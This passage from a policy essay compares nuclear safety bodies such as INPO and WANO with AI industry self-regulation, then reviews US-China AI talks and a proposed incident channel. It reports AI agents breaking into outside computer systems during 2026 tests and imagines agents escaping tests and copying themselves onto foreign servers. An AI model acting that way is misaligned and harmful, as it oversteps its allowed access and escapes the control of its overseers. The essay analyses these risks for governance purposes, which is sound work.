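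The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) on the conference includes another objection, a warning from conference president Rafael Grossi against a "two tiered" system in which some countries would follow stricter rules than others. The 77 parties settled for the Vienna Declaration, which says that owners of existing plants should make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements and that national rules should "take into account" the IAEA's standards. The parties also agreed to cover these principles in their future reports.

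Hans Wanner, Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, said in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". But he called the result a success in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, published by his own agency, ENSI. The reporting duty was a real gain, but the declaration is not legally binding.

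### How the American industry body gained power

INPO has no legal powers either, yet it has changed how plants operate. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each site and give it a confidential rating. Chief executives see every plant ranked from best to worst in a closed session once a year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, so those whose plants rank near the bottom have to face the others.

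Some INPO members resisted at first. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes five years of challenges, after which a review by senior executives gave INPO more authority. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can go to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. INPO's ratings also affect insurance.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator, the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but too little changed. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that top management was to blame, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO's criticism had more effect once the shutdown was costing the owner money every day, and only the NRC could order a shutdown.

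Operators put up with this because they depended on each other. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes the industry's transformation to a shared sense that one company's accident could ruin all of them. The blogger Jack Devanney stresses the US Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident. Each owner can now owe about $160 million per reactor for an accident at another company's plant. The figure was only $5 million in 1979, so liability probably explains INPO's later strength better than its founding. At the time, operators had more to fear from a second accident that turned the public and the NRC against nuclear power.

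### Did the industry body make reactors safer?

American reactors have improved. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. The figure rose to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and has been above 90% in most years since. Reactors that break down less run more, but output is an imperfect measure of safety because an owner can also raise it by postponing repairs. Emergency shutdowns are a more direct measure. A typical reactor had several a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s.

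It is hard to tell how much of this was INPO's doing, because every American operator joined, leaving no outsiders to compare them with. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* gives the NRC's reforms part of the credit. Operators also gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers had raised plants' output by about 10%, mainly through shorter stoppages. INPO probably still helped a good deal with sharing lessons and training.

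Inspections also had gaps. In 1999 the watchdog group POGO complained that the NRC hadn't verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the site of the unheeded 1977 warning, found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage as it grew over several years.

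### Could AI companies copy it?

Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), argues that AI companies are also hostages of one another and could regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did. The companies do share a reputation, and a disaster at one would probably bring new rules for all of them. But most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping another plant, and they ran an existing technology. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers and are racing to build the next model, so neither will readily let the other's engineers inspect its training methods.

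Governments could create some of the missing dependence by making AI companies share liability. In the earlier example, releasing a model early carried a 1% risk of a $50 billion accident, and the developer could pay only $20 billion. If four other developers had to split the remaining $30 billion, each would face an expected loss of $75 million, or $300 million in total. The careless developer's own calculation wouldn't change, but its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it. They would still need a way to do so, such as the power to expel it from a mandatory insurance pool.

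AI accidents are also easier to hide than nuclear ones. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, but no detector abroad would reveal that a model had briefly escaped its developer's controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents (eNCA, *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, 2026). An AI version of WANO could start with such reports, and Chinese developers might join because the reports needn't reveal how a company trains its models. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents, which is closer to the early notification convention than to WANO.

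AI's faster pace of change may be the hardest difference to overcome. Reactors run for 40 years or more with much the same design, so a lesson from one plant can protect similar plants for decades. INPO therefore had time to spend five years establishing its authority. If an AI body took that long, the models it was set up to inspect would have been obsolete for years.

The big American developers are modeling their planned standards body on FINRA, which oversees brokers, rather than on INPO. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects most of the money to come from industry, as INPO's does. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel". His complaint is easier to answer if every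 developer can join and help write the rules, as every American reactor operator could at INPO.

Six AI companies have set dates for carrying out the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). There is no deadline for finishing the audits. Each company will choose its own auditor and write its own standards, so the results may not be comparable, and no chief executive will see a ranking like INPO's. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight, and the Peach Bottom case supports that view.

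### Does AI need its own Chernobyl?

Some AI researchers expect governments to act only after a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in November 2026 that an AI "Chernobyl" would come by the end of 2027. He has in mind an attack on the power supply that does great damage but from which people could recover (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that the head of one AI company privately regards a disaster on that scale as the best case, because otherwise governments won't step in.

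The nuclear record partly supports this, since every shared rule in the table followed an accident. But accidents have also led to secrecy. In 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report, partly because he feared it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States. The same year a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals, and the Soviet government didn't admit it until 1989. After Chernobyl, Soviet officials at first mostly blamed the operators, although Soviet engineers had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power.

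A shock can also make national policies diverge. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while China paused approvals for new ones and then resumed them. Tighter regulation does not always last, either. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how Congress turned against the stricter American rules in the 1990s.

AI has already had smaller shocks. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies broke into real computer systems, and the main American response was the September accord. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. A worse accident might produce stronger rules, but a government that believed it was in a race might instead classify the details to keep its rival from learning from them.

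Three Mile Island did far less harm than Chernobyl or Fukushima, yet it led to the strongest of the industry bodies. The United States already had a regulator that could close plants, and Congress gave the Kemeny Commission the power to compel testimony. Governments could prepare similarly for an AI accident by deciding now who will investigate it and giving the investigators a legal right to the developer's records.

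## What US-China talks on AI have agreed since 2024

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. It is the most practical result so far of talks that began in 2024:

| Meeting | Who took part | What they agreed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials from both governments | No joint statement | A date for a second round |
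| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | What counts as control, and how to check it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | To start government talks on AI | The agenda and the participants |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi, after talks between economic officials | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Which incidents count, and what follows an alert |
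| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, according to the US Treasury Secretary | A joint text |

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation brought technical experts to discuss the dangers of advanced models. Diplomats led the Chinese delegation, and their main concern was American export controls. Afterwards, the US government said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

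The leaders made more progress in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to accept because the United States had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, and no leader wants to give a machine that power. The statement is also vague about what counts as control. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would still make the decision, but might have little besides that warning to base it on.

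Formal talks on AI risks then stopped until 2026.

### Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of what it would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, and could start within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

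The talks took about 18 weeks to start. On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry later said the first AI dialogue had taken place within that round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

One advantage of using the trade talks is that trade officials meet often and have direct access to their leaders. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt work on AI safety, and trade negotiators don't test models.

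Xi's state visit to Washington followed from September 23 to 25. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that it ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government instead published its own list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives AI three sentences, between drug enforcement and two pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The American text is nearly identical, as the passages in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show:

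| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
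| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The differences in status and timing are small, but the difference in name is odder. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text never uses it. This may be only branding, but it would matter in a binding text because "super intelligence" could mean all AI, as Trump uses it, or only systems far more capable than humans, a definition that might exclude every existing model.

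Such differences extend beyond AI. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the readouts of the May summit and finds that both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it. Washington emphasised practical deals, and Beijing a doctrine for the whole relationship.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions".

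These are different rules. A drone that picks its own target on a battlefield would break the first but perhaps not the second, since one strike may not be a major action. Neither rule specifies what a human has to do, so an officer who approves 200 targets in an hour is involved, even with only 18 seconds for each.

The Chinese account doesn't mention the understanding. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the readout from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI "under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The readout presents these as each leader's own remarks, but it records the plan to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship as something the two sides agreed.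 Beijing hasn't publicly committed itself to Bessent's version of the conversation, though he may well have described it accurately. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the understanding would work by November 28.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, saying that the leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. The Xinhua readout doesn't include that phrase. BigGo Finance may have meant the human involvement and "other safeguards" in military use that AsiaOne mentions in a report from Reuters. BigGo Finance also said the leaders had agreed to maintain their trade truce, but Reuters reported two days later that the truce's fate would probably be settled in December. Treating the guardrails as an agreement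 would be a mistake without better evidence.

The Trump administration opposes global AI rules. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. But neither the AI passages in the September texts nor Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions global rules, so they don't show that he rejected such rules in his talks with Xi. A dialogue between two governments is consistent with his position because it gives no international body any authority.

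According to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), the declaration that the three leaders issued in Shenzhen the same day covered UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. The leaders passed up the chance to extend the Lima statement on nuclear weapons to Russia.

### Why the two governments started talking again

Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, is part of the explanation. On May 13, 2026, the day Trump arrived in Beijing, CICIR, a prominent Chinese foreign policy think tank, published an essay that used Mythos to illustrate how quickly AI was advancing. The essay warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Bessent's concern about non-state actors is also consistent with this explanation, because neither government wants criminals to have such a model.

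But before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, some Chinese experts already wanted to resume the talks. Concordia AI reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for this in January, and that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February. Trade probably helped as well, since Trump and Xi already planned to meet several times in 2026 and a dialogue on AI was easy to announce.

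In summer 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. These incidents came too late to explain the May agreement, but they are a more likely reason for the incident channel, which the Chinese announcement in May hadn't mentioned. They also made more concrete a warning from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who had pointed out in May that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. For example, an American agent that escaped from a test and entered a Chinese bank's network would look much like an American cyberattack.

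### How an incident channel would work

Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when a model from its own country causes serious trouble. Suppose an American company's agent gets out of a test and starts breaking into the computers of a Chinese port. A useful warning would take several steps:

1. The company notices the escape and tells the US government.
2. American officials decide whether it is serious enough to report.
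3. They alert an office in Beijing.
4. That office passes the warning to the port and finds out what the agent is doing there.
5. The two sides share enough information to stop it.

The public statements clearly cover only the third step, and they don't specify which offices would send and receive the alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the staffing, the thresholds and the duties after an alert were still unknown on November 17.

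The first step may be the weakest. A company that has lost control of an agent has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and may not know where the agent has gone. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but usually gives them 15 days, by which time the port would probably have found the agent on its own.

A notification threshold is hard to set because countries must be able to apply it before anyone understands the incident. The Soviet Union and the United States set one for nuclear accidents in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The 1986 early notification convention applies when radiation may cross a border. An AI agreement could require an alert whenever a developer loses control of an agent that has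 reached a computer in the other country. That rule would cover the port case, but not a model that had escaped and copied itself onto servers in a third country such as Brazil.

An alert also has to be believable. Suppose Beijing finds the agent and thinks there is an even chance that it is an attack. If Washington always reports accidents but would falsely call one attack in five an accident, an alert lowers Beijing's estimate to about 17%. If Washington would lie about four attacks in five, the alert lowers it only to 44%. Hearing nothing also changes the estimate, raising it from 50% to 62% if half of all accidents go unreported and Washington would lie about one attack in five. A patchy reporting system could therefore make some accidents look more hostile than they would with no channel at all.

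This is a reason to use the channel often, even for minor incidents, so that each side learns how the other reports. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first crisis. Existing lines of communication have failed without that habit. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the US ambassador struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two militaries promised in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which could help if an AI incident involved their forces.

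### What the dialogue could do next

On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to proposing talks on a technical standard.

American researchers disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. The think tank IAPS favours notification, in which each side shares facts without accepting any limits. Researchers at Brookings favour a modest technical exchange, and several Chinese experts want something similar. Xiao calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggests comparing test methods, agreeing on terminology and rehearsing AI emergencies, either together or in parallel. Parallel exercises are an attractive place to start because two teams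 could work through the same imaginary accident and compare decisions without showing each other an AI model.

Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would build on the Lima statement instead. He wants other nuclear powers to join it, and Washington and Beijing to agree on red lines for AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic. His plan addresses the gravest danger, but compliance would be very hard to verify because few military systems are more secret.

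Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets conditions that American negotiators may find harder to accept. She wants both sides to exchange incident reports and evaluation methods, but says China wouldn't accept rules that the United States defined alone. CAISI isn't currently publishing its evaluations, so the United States would be asking China for more openness than the United States offers. Cai also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models. Yet Bessent has complained that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, and he could hardly keep powerful models from criminals without restricting some published weights, which would mainly affect Chinese companies.

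A larger bargain might overcome this by trading American chips for Chinese safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, rejects such a trade. The case against it is strong, because Washington can't take back chips after delivering them and Beijing could break a promise that nobody can check. China doesn't seem eager for the chips on offer either; Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200. The best argument for a bargain is that neither side will accept a burdensome limit without getting something in return, but rented computing power would be safer to offer than chips.

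### How close this comes to enforcement

The talks have only begun the first of the five steps that enforcement needs. The two governments have agreed on subjects to discuss and a channel for exchanging incident warnings, but not on a standard that a tester could apply, so neither country has anything to write into law yet. Testing before deployment is on Bessent's agenda for the dialogue. Each side chooses what to report through the incident channel, and the published terms include no penalty for staying silent, so the channel doesn't provide verification.

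Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told AP that the September results' emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). That is a fair reading of the plans, but the Geneva talks never led to a second meeting, and the new dialogue may not have met either. There appears to be no public report that it met in November as planned. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced within a week that the new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting on November 13 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The AI officials may have met privately, or the governments may be counting the leaders' own conversation in Shenzhen as the meeting.

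Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They have to complete tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each country, and their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. Neither government seems to have announced a decision on AI for that meeting. They could still use the meeting to name the offices that would send and receive alerts, which wouldn't require either side to make concessions on chips.
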